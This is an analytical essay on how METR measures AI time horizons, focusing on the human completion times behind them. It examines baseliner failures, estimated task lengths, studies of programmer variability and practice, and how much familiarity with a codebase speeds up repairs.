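If evaluators know how often people fail at tasks of each length, they can estimate a time horizon for people too. Kwa and colleagues tried this by fitting the same kind of curve to the baseliners' successes and failures. They got a horizon of about an hour and a half, much shorter than the eight hours or so one would expect, given that METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours.

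Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because so many of the failures seemed to result from how they paid people. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI overtook experienced professionals in early 2025, since o3's horizon in the same paper is 110 minutes. The payment explanation is plausible. An engineer at work who gets stuck on a 90-minute job can ask a colleague or try again the next morning, and few employers would keep someone who abandoned half of such jobs.

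The explanation would be stronger with a count of failures by cause. Failures caused by the pay scheme are a good reason to distrust the 90-minute figure and a fairly good reason to leave failed attempts out of the task lengths, but failures caused by the difficulty of the task don't justify either. Kwa and colleagues say that a substantial fraction of the failures had causes that don't apply to AI, which leaves the number of other failures unknown.

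Some people would use the human failures to set a different standard for AI. METR applies the same 50% mark to tasks of every length, but people also succeed at less than 50% of very long tasks, so it may be unfair to demand this of a model before calling it as good as a person. The alternative is to plot success rate against task length for both the model and people, and find the length at which the two curves cross. The model is more reliable than people up to that length and less reliable beyond it.

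For GPT-5, this crossing point was about four and a half hours, while its 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Both the model and METR's baseliners were less likely than not to complete a four-hour task.

The trouble is that the crossing point can move enormously when the curves have similar slopes. With the formula that METR uses for its horizons, the two curves cross at the task length t for which

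β_AI(log h_AI − log t) = β_people(log h_people − log t)

Suppose that people have a horizon of 90 minutes and β = 0.40, and that a model has a horizon of 120 minutes. Only the model's β changes from one row to the next:

| The model's β | Length at which people become more reliable |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.6 hours |
| 0.45 | 20 hours |
| 0.41 | 23 years |

The model's 50% horizon is two hours in every row. As its slope approaches the human slope, the curves become almost parallel and the crossing point moves towards infinity.

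AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model's success curve crosses that of METR's baseliners at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. If better-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on METR's longest tasks, the crossing point drops to 36 minutes. Nobody has timed such people, so the data don't show whether the model was more reliable than a professional on tasks of every realistic length or only on those shorter than about 36 minutes.

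The comparison is still reasonable to want, because an employer choosing between a person and an AI system cares how often each fails, and a fixed 50% mark leaves out the person's failures. To make the comparison useful, evaluators would have to encourage persistence, for example by paying a bonus that grows with the difficulty of the task, or by requiring people to spend a set number of hours on a task before starting another. Both would make each baseline more expensive.

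### Lengths that nobody timed

Kwa and colleagues count 169 tasks, of which 148 have human baselines and 21 have only estimated times. All 21 are HCAST tasks, so METR had no human timing it was willing to use for more than a fifth of that collection.

These estimates are better than pure guesses. METR made sure that at least one person had completed every task, but many of those people were its own staff or worked under looser conditions. It left their attempts out of the baselines. Researchers instead used the times from these trial runs, along with the times for similar tasks, to estimate a task's length. An employee who helped design a task may well complete it faster than an outsider would, so the researchers have to judge how much time to add.

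The share of task lengths that were estimated rather than timed rose from 12% in the 2025 paper to 29% in the suite of 228 tasks. In that suite, METR used an expert's estimate when it could not get timings or considered them invalid, for instance because too few people had succeeded. The estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, which is one reason Cotra doesn't take the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The best models fail mainly on long tasks, so their horizons depend heavily on the task lengths METR is least sure of.

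Long tasks make it hard for METR to time more people. Suppose it wanted three successful attempts at a task that takes a 40-hour week, and half of all attempts failed, each after a full week. It would need six attempts, or 240 hours of paid work. Ten such tasks would take 2,400 hours, almost as much as all the baselines in the 2025 paper combined. Few skilled professionals can take a week off work to do a test, and those who can may differ from the rest.

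METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, goes further in this direction with its estimates for much longer tasks. Its full title ends with "and are getting harder to measure". For horizons of a week or more, the human completion time is increasingly someone's estimate of how long a person would take.

AI models can produce such estimates at almost no cost. *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) applies METR's method to WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems. Its author could not afford to pay people to solve the problems, and instead asked four AI models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) how long a median AI researcher without AI assistance would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%, on each problem.

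The models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author's own estimates for three of the problems, made before seeing the models', were lower by a factor of three for the easiest score and eight for the hardest. The author suspects that the models' estimates don't account for how resourceful people become when they have weeks to spend. They could, for example, label the data by hand or work out how the problem's designer had generated it. However, the author's figures are also guesses, because nobody has timed a person on any of the 17 problems.

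Using the models' estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML, roughly three times METR's figure for the same model. Adjusting the estimates to match the author's guesses shortens the horizons by a factor of three to eight, which brings them close to METR's. The author thinks this agreement is probably a coincidence. The doubling time changes much less, from 4.8 to 5.7 months, because the adjustment is fairly close to dividing every estimate by the same factor.

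To help the AI estimators judge difficulty, the author showed them programs that other AI models had written for the same problem, along with those programs' scores. Where no AI model had reached a given score, there was no program to show, so the estimators may have given long human times to the problems that AI finds hard. AI success would then fall as the estimated human time rose, even if it were unrelated to real human times, and the smooth curves in the results would be partly an effect of the prompt. Timing a few people on a few of the problems would be enough to check.

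## How skill and practice change completion times

METR bases many task lengths on only two or three successful attempts. This matters because competent programmers can take quite different amounts of time on the same task. Researchers have timed programmers on identical tasks since the 1960s, and in their best-known result the slowest person took 28 times as long as the fastest. That ratio is badly misleading, but the differences that remain after correction can still change a task's length by half.

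### The 28:1 ratio

In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968) tested whether people debug programs faster at a terminal (online) than when they submit each run and wait for the output (offline). Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs, one that interpreted algebraic equations and one that found the only path through a 20-by-20 maze. Each programmer debugged one program online and the other offline, where the output came back after two hours.

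Online debugging was faster, but the differences between people were much more striking. On the algebra program, the slowest person spent 170 hours debugging and the fastest spent six, which gives the 28:1 ratio. On the maze program, the times ranged from one hour to 26. Sackman and his colleagues concluded that employers could make vast savings by identifying and removing poor performers.

Much of the gap came from working conditions rather than ability. Dickey (1981) points out in *Programmer Variability* that the person who took 170 hours worked offline in machine language, the computer's own elementary instructions, while the person who took six hours worked online in a high-level language, which is much easier to write. Only the offline programmers had to wait two hours for output, and their recorded hours included those waits.

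Several researchers have since tried to compare people working under similar conditions. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) separated online from offline work, then left out the three people who had used machine language. Dickey also allowed for how well people already knew the computer system. *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (Jørgensen) averaged the ratio over small groups that did the same task in the same environment.

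| Who is compared | Slowest to fastest |
|---|---|
| All 12 programmers, as first published | 28:1 |
| Only people working in the same mode (Prechelt) | 14:1 |
| Same mode, high-level language only (Prechelt) | 9.5:1 |
| After allowing for mode, language and knowledge of the system (Dickey) | 5:1 |
| Average over groups of four or five (Jørgensen) | 4:1 |

Even a 5:1 ratio in completion times can depend heavily on one person. Among the eight programmers Dickey compared directly, one with three years' experience took five times as long as six of the others.

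In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, Lampson warned against reading too much into these results and complained that Grant and Sackman had failed to consider what their numbers meant. The critique appeared directly after their original paper, but people kept quoting the ratio for decades.

### Why extremes exaggerate

The ratio of the slowest completion time to the fastest depends on how many people take part. A larger group is more likely to include someone who has a terrible week, and that one person's time determines the result.

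Some arithmetic shows how strong this effect is. Assume that completion times are log-normal, as METR's roughly are, and that a typical person in the slower half takes twice as long as a typical person in the faster half. The natural logarithms of the times then have a standard deviation of about 0.51. If d is the average gap between the highest and lowest of n values from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, the typical ratio of slowest to fastest is

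ratio = e^(0.51 × d)

| People timed (n) | d | Typical ratio of slowest to fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 3.26 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 28 |

The programmers vary by the same amount in every row. In a group of a thousand, the slowest would typically take 28 times as long as the fastest, even though most people differ by a factor of about two.

Prechelt recommends splitting people into a slower and a faster half and dividing the slower half's median time by the faster half's. This is the same as dividing the 75th percentile of the times by the 25th, and one extreme person barely affects it. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) gives an example from a later experiment of Prechelt's. Among the people who used Java, the longest time was 63 hours and the shortest was 3.8, a ratio of 17. The 75th and 25th percentiles were 18.5 and 7.25 hours,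 a ratio of about 2.6.

Prechelt also collected 1,491 timings of 614 people on 61 tasks from earlier experiments. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter typically took only two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. Times varied most when people wrote new programs and less when they had to understand or modify existing ones.

In most of these experiments, some people stopped before they had a complete and correct solution, so they could look fast because they did poor work. People reviewing code for mistakes could stop whenever they liked, and their times were fairly similar. Prechelt thinks differences in ability mostly affected the quality of their reviews instead.

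In RE-Bench, a more skilled baseliner gets a higher score in the same eight hours, so hiring more skilled baseliners would raise the pass mark for AI systems without changing the recorded length of the tasks.

### Students, professionals and years of experience

Most of the people in Prechelt's collection were computer science students. Professionals might vary less in their completion times, because employers have selected them, or more, because their training and careers are more diverse. Prechelt suspected they might vary more, but he also cites a 1984 study by DeMarco and Lister in which 166 professionals from 35 organisations did the same task, and the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half.

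Sackman and colleagues ran a second experiment with nine trainees. The standard deviation of the trainees' results was typically 66% of the average, compared with 82% for the experienced programmers. They thought this might be partly because the experienced group had harder problems and more varied backgrounds. The experiments don't show whether professionals are faster than students, because the two groups did different tasks, but they suggest that professionals vary at least about as much as students do.

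Jørgensen gives more recent figures for four groups made up mostly or entirely of professionals. He measured productivity as one divided by the time taken, so someone who finishes in half the time is twice as productive.

| Developers | Work | Average time per task | Productivity at the 90th percentile divided by the 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 consultants from Norwegian companies | 5 changes to a web system | 4–12 hours | 2.8–3.5 |
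| 494 people on a US training course | 10 programs in the language C | 3–7 hours | 3.5–6.5 |
| 100 employees of two Eastern European outsourcing companies | 5 Java tasks | 8–40 minutes | 1.3–2.8 |
| 16 employees of outsourcing companies in Europe and Asia | 1 small web project | 41 hours | 3.8 |

Across all 21 tasks, a developer at the 90th percentile was on average about four times as productive as one at the 10th, and the top half was 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half. The median developer in each group had between four and seven years' experience, similar to METR's baseliners, who average about five. The 16 people in the last row had also satisfied previous clients and passed a trial task. Hiring experienced people with good references therefore does not ensure that they are equally productive.

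Requiring more experience probably wouldn't narrow the gaps between programmers much either. Jørgensen found that gaps in productivity stayed about the same as experience increased. Years of experience are a poor predictor of a programmer's performance, and specialised knowledge related to the task seems to be a better one.

Written tests can also fail to predict performance. Sackman and his colleagues tested their programmers on basic programming knowledge. The trainees' scores matched their course grades, but neither predicted how they did in the experiment. The experienced programmers' scores also had no detectable relationship with their performance. The samples were tiny, so the experiment could have missed a modest relationship.

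This limits what readers can infer from METR's description of its baseliners. Their years of experience and their universities suggest that they are capable, but give little idea of how fast they are compared with other engineers. METR could find out by giving them programming tasks that a large and varied group of professionals had already done and seeing where they rank.

### Who is left after the failures

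Jørgensen's third group also shows how dropping failed attempts can hide differences in skill. He counted only solutions of acceptable quality. On the first task, 96 of the 100 developers succeeded, and those at the 90th percentile were 2.7 times as productive as those at the 10th. On the fifth task, only 15 succeeded, and the ratio among them was 1.3.

The fifth task was hard enough to exclude most of the developers, and the few who passed happened to work at similar speeds, so their similar times don't mean the developers had become more alike. METR averages only successful attempts, which could hide differences between engineers in the same way on its hardest tasks. Even if two baseliners both finish in about six hours, an average engineer might need twelve or never finish.

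It is less clear whether people differ more on longer tasks. Prechelt compared tasks with average times from a few minutes to many hours and found that people differed no more on the longer ones, and if anything less. Jørgensen thinks people differ more on complex work, and cites the 41-hour web project, where carefully chosen developers still differed by almost a factor of four. That is one project with 16 people, though. Prechelt's evidence covers far more tasks, but none that take a week, the length for which METR now most needs human times.

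### Fast on one task, slow on the next

Someone who is fast on one task may be slow on another. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) mentions a small study by Curtis in which the time the same developer took to fix defects seemed to vary a lot from task to task.

Jørgensen measured this in the two groups where everyone did every task. His model splits a developer's result into three parts:

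log(productivity) = task + developer + remainder

The task part reflects how long the task takes people in general, and the developer part reflects how fast that person is across all the tasks. The remainder is whatever these two don't explain. In the group of 494, the developer part had a variance of 0.22 and the remainder 0.13, so the remainder accounted for 37% of the variation between people on the same task. In the group of 20, it accounted for 36%.

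A developer in the larger group who was one standard deviation slower than average took about 1.6 times as long across all the tasks. A developer's time on any one task was often a factor of 1.4 above or below what their general speed would predict.

Jørgensen treats the remaining variation as random, but some of it may be familiarity. A developer who has written a similar program before will be unusually fast on that task but no faster on the others. Each person did each task once, so the model can't separate familiarity from luck. This matters to an evaluator because luck averages out as more people do the task, but the effect of familiarity doesn't if the evaluator recruits everyone from a group that rarely does that kind of work.

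These variances give a rough idea of how much a task's length depends on who attempts it. If METR's baseliners vary as much as the 494 developers did, one person's time would be within a factor of 1.8 of the pool's typical time in about two-thirds of cases. With two people the factor is 1.5, and with four it is 1.3. If METR estimates a task's length at four hours from two successful attempts, the typical time for its pool could easily be two and a half hours or six.

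### What practice saves

Familiarity with the language and computer system may explain some of the apparent differences in skill in the 1960s experiment. According to Dickey, only eight of the 12 programmers already knew the recommended high-level language, and one of the two groups had 4.6 times as much experience as the other with the type of computer system they used. Two of the three people who chose machine language had the longest debugging times. They may have been poor programmers, or they may have taken longer because they used machine language to avoid a high-level language they didn't know.

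Sackman and colleagues suggested that beginners differ mainly in general programming ability, which develops with experience into separate skills that depend on what each person has worked on. If this is right, two excellent engineers could each be much faster than the other on the kind of problem they know best, and it would make little sense to ask whose time is the correct human time.

Researchers can study practice separately by having people repeat a task, because someone's fourth attempt differs from their first mainly in how much practice they have had. Lui and Chan (2006) did this with 24 developers, eight working alone and 16 in pairs, who wrote the same application four times. A common way to describe such learning is a power law:

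T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(n) is the time for the nth attempt, and b measures how quickly the person improves. For example, if the first attempt takes four hours and b is 0.5, the next three take about 2.8, 2.3 and 2 hours. More than half of that two-hour improvement comes between the first and second attempts, and the fourth attempt is less than 20 minutes faster than the third.

Employees rarely write the same program twice, so practice saves them less time on each new job than repeating the same program would. But many of their jobs resemble earlier ones, while a baseliner is often solving a kind of problem for the first time, when it takes longest.

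Baseliners can also gain practice during the project. HCAST groups similar tasks into families, and one family includes making a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five one. If the same contractor does both, the second will probably take them less time than it would take a newcomer. The difference between the two recorded times would then depend partly on which crossword they made first.

METR's review of 50 recordings gives some idea of how much time people lose when they are out of practice. The baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of techniques, and someone who had used the same techniques that week could skip most of that. If they skipped all of it and otherwise worked at the same speed, they would finish a one-hour task in less than 45 minutes. They would probably also make fewer false starts, which would save more time.

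Practice with METR's own setup also saves time, especially on short tasks. People only need to learn how to submit an answer once, so a contractor's first ten-minute task may take longer than an equally difficult one later. METR could reduce this effect by giving people practice tasks before timing them.

Unfamiliarity also affected METR's test on its own code. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors sometimes didn't know what DVC (a tool for managing versions of data) was or needed a reminder of what bootstrapping (a statistical method) was. A programmer could have learned both at another company, so some of the contractors' large disadvantage came from unfamiliarity with general tools and techniques, in addition to their lack of context. The AI models consistently had this knowledge, so gaps in a contractor's knowledge can lengthen the human completion time for a task without making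 it harder for the models.

### METR's checks on its baseliners

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their baseliners' skills vary significantly. They try to give people tasks that suit them, but say that this matching is unlikely to be perfect. To see how much it matters, they repeated their analysis in three ways:

- using baseliners whose abilities they were very confident in
- using the best time for each task that had at least two baselines
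- using the worst time for each of those tasks

They describe the results of these and several other checks as "largely robust", but don't give a separate doubling time or set of horizons for each choice of baseliner. They ran the checks on a slightly different version of the analysis, with some different baselines. Their confidence in particular people was subjective, so it is hard to know how skilled the trusted group was.

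The results could be robust even if the choice of baseliner makes a big difference to task lengths. If METR's baseliners vary like Jørgensen's 494 developers, the slower of two people typically takes almost twice as long as the faster. Switching from best times to worst times would then roughly double the lengths of tasks with two baselines. If short and long tasks alike doubled in length, AI horizons would also double, but their doubling time would not change. The checks therefore support METR's estimate of the rate of progress more than any particular horizon length in hours.

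METR's best and worst times cover only part of the possible variation, because they come from people recruited in the same way. The comparison also excludes tasks with fewer than two baselines, including those whose lengths researchers had to estimate. Completion times for a less skilled engineer, or for one who does the same kind of task every week, could fall well outside METR's range.

RE-Bench isn't much of an independent check, because its baseliners came from the same pool as HCAST's and had the same incentives. Any difference between the two could also be due to RE-Bench's different rules.

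### More skilled but less practised

If METR's baseliners are as skilled as Kwa and colleagues believe, the task lengths understate how long an average engineer would take. But the baseliners also lack practice at the work, and someone who does it regularly would be faster.

A rough calculation shows how the two errors might combine. Assume that a typical baseliner is as fast as a typical member of the faster half of the profession. If the slower half takes twice as long as the faster half, a median engineer takes about 1.4 times as long as the baseliner (the square root of two). Assume also that regular practice saves a quarter of the time. A task that takes the baseliner an hour would then take other people:

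| | New to this kind of task | Practised at it |
|---|---|---|
| As skilled as the baseliner | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Median engineer | 85 minutes | 64 minutes |

With these numbers, the errors almost cancel in only one case in the table, that of a median engineer who does this kind of work regularly. Employers usually give a job to someone who has done similar ones, so the right-hand column is normally more relevant.

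Both assumptions are uncertain. METR hasn't measured how its baseliners compare with the rest of the profession, and practice may save much more than a quarter of the time. If it halved the time, the practised median engineer would need 42 minutes, and METR's one-hour figure would overstate that engineer's time too. The relative effects of skill and practice will also differ between tasks. Practice should matter most when a task depends on an obscure tool, while skill should matter most when the problem is difficult but everybody knows the tools.

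Top engineers would be faster still, as Kwa acknowledges. In Jørgensen's data, a developer at the 90th percentile is roughly twice as productive as the median, although part of that gap is luck or familiarity with the task. Such a developer would need about 42 minutes for the task in the table if new to this kind of work, and 32 if practised. To estimate how much of its best engineers' time a system could save, an AI company would have to cut METR's one-hour figure roughly in half, before allowing for how well those engineers know the company's own code.

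## How knowledge of the codebase changes completion times

Skill and practice can each change a completion time by a factor of about two. Knowing the code can matter far more, at least for small repairs. When METR gave contractors some repairs to its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. This multiplier comes from only four comparisons and would probably be much smaller on long tasks, though readers sometimes apply it to all of METR's results.

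### METR's test on its own code

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. Someone who notices a problem describes it briefly in an issue. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change that a reviewer has to approve before it becomes part of the code.

Kwa and colleagues chose five recent issues from one of METR's internal repositories and split one that contained two unrelated jobs, which made six tasks. The tasks were repairs that METR's staff had needed for their own work, not exercises written as a test. The researchers recorded how long the maintainers took, asked outside contractors to fix the same issues, and ran three AI models on them.

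No program scored the results. Maintainers reviewed each solution as they would an ordinary pull request and gave it one of four scores:

- 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rewriting
- 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could accept it
- 0.75 if they had quibbles but could still accept it
- 1 if they could accept it as it was

Contractors' times exist for four of the six tasks:

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score |
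|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.75 |

In Issue 1, a step in METR's analysis that draws charts stopped with an error message because the folder where it was supposed to save a chart didn't exist. The natural repair is to make the program create the folder first, which takes a line or two of code. A maintainer who recognises the message and knows which file draws the charts can do this almost immediately. The contractor's repair was just as good, so the extra 76 minutes went on working out what to change.

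Issue 8 was harder. Apart from its title, the whole description was "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the data and recalculating the result for each one. METR gives less weight to tasks from families with many similar tasks, so a task from a family of four counts half as much as one that is alone in its family. If a random sample contains only one of those four tasks, the program should presumably count it in full. A maintainer would know which weights the issue meant and where the program calculates them. The contractor had to work this out from the description, and after nearly two hours had a solution that the maintainers couldn't accept without changes.

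### How three AI models did

The models were GPT-4o, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1, all from 2024. Most attempted each task five times or more, and their average scores were:

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
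| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | Not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 minutes | Not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Issue 11 was the simplest for the maintainers, who only had to write simple comments in ten files. However, the models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts at it.

At the time, o1 had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes. If maintainers' times were a good guide to difficulty for AI, o1 should have completed most five-minute tasks and more than half of the 20-minute ones. Its failures on issues 8 and 11 are much less surprising if those tasks are treated as taking 113 and 93 minutes. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that time horizons correspond better to the labour of someone with little context than to the labour of someone who knows the code.

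However, AI performance only loosely matches contractors' times. On issues 1 and 9-2, which took contractors more than an hour, o1 did about as well as the maintainers' times would predict and much better than the contractors' times would. Six tasks are too few to show which set of times predicts AI performance better in general.

The models also struggled for a different reason from the contractors. They could use the tools, which some contractors didn't know, but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. If an AI developer improved a model's handling of large codebases, the model would no longer roughly match the contractors, who would be no faster than before. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this part of the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

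### How far to trust the multiplier

METR's lowest ratio, about five, comes from issue 8, where the contractor's solution still needed work. Finishing it would have taken longer, so the real ratio for that issue is higher. For the three solutions that the maintainers could accept, the ratio ranges from 14 to 19. One of those three, issue 9-2, is not quite a fair comparison because the contractor did a slightly different version of the task.

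Small errors in the maintainers' times would change the ratios a lot. Three of the four times are exactly five minutes, which suggests that somebody rounded them. For issue 1, the ratio would be 27 if the maintainer took three minutes and 10 if the maintainer took eight.

Each contractor's time also comes from a single attempt, and competent developers can take very different amounts of time on the same task, as Jørgensen's data show. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if the contractor on issue 1 took three times as long as a typical contractor would, the typical contractor would still have taken more than five times as long as the maintainer.

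It is harder to tell how much of the gap is due to context. The maintainers were METR employees, presumably selected for being good at this kind of work, as Samuel Albanie notes in a comment on METR's paper. They also used METR's tools regularly, so the multiplier reflects skill and familiarity with the tools as well as context. To isolate context, METR would have to time equally good engineers who use the same tools at another organisation.

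The gap probably varies between codebases too. Borg, Tornhill and Mones (2023), in *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues*, studied 40 private repositories from 18 companies. In low-quality files, developers who had made less than a tenth of the past changes to the file took 45% longer to make changes of fewer than five lines and 93% longer to make changes of 20 lines or more. All three researchers work for CodeScene, whose software rated the quality of the code. An outsider would probably lose much less time on a tidy, well-documented project than on a neglected one, but METR's four comparisons all come from a single repository.

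In the same research, most changes to low-quality files came from developers who had done little of the previous work on them. These developers knew their company's tools and could ask colleagues for help, but they were partly outsiders to the code they were changing. If a maintainer makes a repair in five minutes, that may therefore be a poor estimate of how long the average employee would need.

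METR's experiment shows that a skilled outsider can take more than ten times as long as a maintainer on some short, real repairs. METR's benchmark tasks need far less context than these repairs did, so an expert would have less of an advantage on them, and the ratios from the experiment can't be used to convert time horizons into expert times. For example, dividing a two-hour horizon by five and by 18 gives 24 minutes and about seven minutes, but this doesn't show that the AI system can only do tasks that take an expert that long. METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate experts' times, but gives no figure for how much.

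### How context saves time

According to Kwa and colleagues, maintainers can guess a bug's cause from past bugs in the same software, find the faulty code quickly, and judge from their organisation's priorities whether to apply a quick patch or a more thorough repair.

According to *How Developers Choose Debugging Strategies for Challenging Web Application Defects* (2025), developers who know a codebase well tend to form a hypothesis about the cause of a defect and test it. In an unfamiliar codebase, they usually start by following the code forward to learn how it is organised. In the earlier example of the shop that charged customers twice, an employee who remembered a similar fault could check the clock change first, while a newcomer might read the whole payment process before thinking of the clock change.

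Finding the right place in the code can take a long time because there is so much of it. The repositories in the study by Borg and colleagues averaged about 3,500 files and 781,000 lines. Reading that many lines at one per second would take 217 hours, or more than five working weeks. Developers don't read everything before fixing a bug, but an outsider has to decide what to skip, while a maintainer may already know which files are relevant.

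Context also helps people judge whether a repair is good enough. METR had both maintainers and contractors score the solutions. The maintainers' scores were more consistent, with correlations of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for the contractors. Someone who can't tell whether another person's change is acceptable will probably also find it hard to know when their own is finished.

Automatic tests don't remove this difficulty. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a follow-up by METR on issues from SWE-bench, a collection of open-source problems. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed the tests, because they broke the project's conventions, damaged unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. A maintainer knows most of these conventions without looking them up, but an outsider may only learn of one when a reviewer objects.

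Reviewing is also faster for people who know the code. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a solution, and contractors took eight. This gap is much smaller than the one in repair times, perhaps because a proposed change already shows the reviewer where to look.

### How long newcomers take to catch up

People disagree about when somebody "knows" a codebase. In *GazePrinter* (2026), 14 participants said they would need hours to understand a new one, and eight said they would need days. Some meant getting a general overview, while others meant understanding the code well enough to change it. Most of the participants were novices, and several normally worked on larger codebases than those in the experiment. Their answers are best read as estimates of how long it takes to get started.

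Developers who join a project take a long time to match an experienced colleague's output. Zhou and Mockus (2010) counted the tasks that developers finished each month. In three small and medium-sized projects, the number rose for a few months after developers joined and then levelled off. In a large project, it took up to 12 months to level off. But developers were also taking on harder tasks over time. After adjusting for difficulty, Zhou and Mockus found that productivity kept rising throughout the three years they measured.

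*Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, compared new hires at Microsoft with the median existing employee across eight product groups with several thousand developers. New hires caught up first in the number of changes they submitted, then in the number of lines they changed, and last in the number of files. The researchers attribute this order to the broader understanding of the software needed to change many files. A contractor who can repair one file on the first day may therefore need much longer to become able to redesign something that affects fifty.

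Experience elsewhere didn't help new hires catch up. Mid-level and senior hires took about 22% longer than entry-level ones to reach the usual number of files changed, and about 20% longer to submit their first change. This doesn't mean that experience makes people slower to learn, since senior people may have got harder assignments or spent more of their time on work other than code. It does suggest that experience elsewhere is a poor substitute for time on the project, which matters for METR because its baseliners have strong CVs but haven't worked on the project before.

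Some of what newcomers have to learn is the technology rather than the context around the codebase. DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time* summarises survey research at Google, where the three biggest obstacles were learning a new technology, poor or missing documentation, and finding the people with the right expertise. An engineer who already knew the technology would avoid the first obstacle but still face the other two. The Microsoft hires similarly said that mentors and prior knowledge of the programming languages generally helped them, while missing documentation and waiting for access permissions slowed them down.

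Newcomers do most of this learning while they work. Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021) report in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* that onboarding consists mainly of engineering tasks, such as fixing bugs and building small features. A new employee's early repairs therefore take longer partly because they are also training for later ones. A contractor who does a single repair spends the same extra time but gets no further use from what they learn.

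### Does the advantage shrink on long tasks?

METR's contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers on the four issues. These differences vary much less than the ratios do, which suggests that an outsider needs a roughly fixed amount of extra time to get started, about 80 minutes in this repository. That is a large addition to a five-minute repair but a negligible one to a month of work.

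A simple formula shows how the ratio would change. Suppose a maintainer needs m minutes, and an outsider first spends c minutes learning the code and then takes k times as long as the maintainer over the work itself. Then

outsider's time ÷ maintainer's time = k + c/m

The table compares two possibilities. In one, the outsider spends 80 minutes learning and then works as fast as the maintainer (c = 80, k = 1). In the other, the outsider spends 70 minutes learning and then works at half the maintainer's speed (c = 70, k = 2).

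| Maintainer's time | Ratio if the outsider fully catches up | Ratio if the outsider stays half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17 | 16 |
| 20 minutes | 5 | 5.5 |
| 235 minutes | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 week (40 hours) | 1.03 | 2.03 |
| 1 month (167 hours) | 1.01 | 2.01 |

METR's four comparisons are about equally consistent with outsiders catching up completely and with their staying half as fast as maintainers. The two predictions differ only on longer tasks, for which METR has no contractor times in this repository. Issue 9-1, which took a maintainer 235 minutes, would have been a useful test, because a contractor would have needed a little over five hours if outsiders catch up and nine hours if they don't. METR's small check on SWE-bench Verified is slight evidence that the gap shrinks, since contractors far exceeded the estimated times for some of the shortest repairs but not for two longer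 ones.

In an online discussion of METR's paper, one commenter guessed that existing context would make someone two to four times faster on a month-long task that depends heavily on context, and hardly any faster on some others. A task that takes an insider one month might take an outsider two, or perhaps six in an especially tricky field. The commenter reasoned that the multiplier of five to 18 comes from people who had spent months learning the code before applying that knowledge to a very short task.

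These guesses imply an initial learning time much longer than 80 minutes. If an outsider needs two months for a one-month task and ends up as fast as an insider, they must have spent a month learning. That is plausible, because a month-long project involves far more of the code than a missing-folder problem does. The ratio can therefore shrink more slowly than the table suggests, even if outsiders catch up.

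The ramp-up studies make it very unlikely that a multiplier of 16 would apply to a month's work, which would then take an outsider 16 months. In the large project that Zhou and Mockus studied, newcomers took at most a year to reach a steady monthly rate of completed tasks, and they did useful work in the meantime. But the same study gives reason to doubt that insiders' advantage disappears within a month, because newcomers' productivity, adjusted for task difficulty, was still rising after three years.

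Kwa and colleagues use a version of the shrinking argument to explain their choice of one month as a milestone for AI, which is around when new employees begin to finish onboarding and produce economic value. An AI system with a one-month horizon could therefore learn about an organisation as a new employee does, and then do work that requires that context. This hypothesis is reasonable, but results on METR's tasks can't confirm it, because a system could complete month-long tasks that come with all the necessary information and still be bad at discovering what nobody has written down.

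Unwritten knowledge is the main reason to expect a lasting advantage for insiders. In a passage that Albanie quotes, the researchers who built HCAST say that most engineers' tasks depend on "prior context that may not be easy to compactly describe." A person can read code for a month without learning that a customer hates a certain feature, or that another team plans to delete part of the program. They have to ask, and they may not know there is anything to ask about. Longer projects give an outsider more time to learn these things, but also involve more decisions that depend on knowing them.

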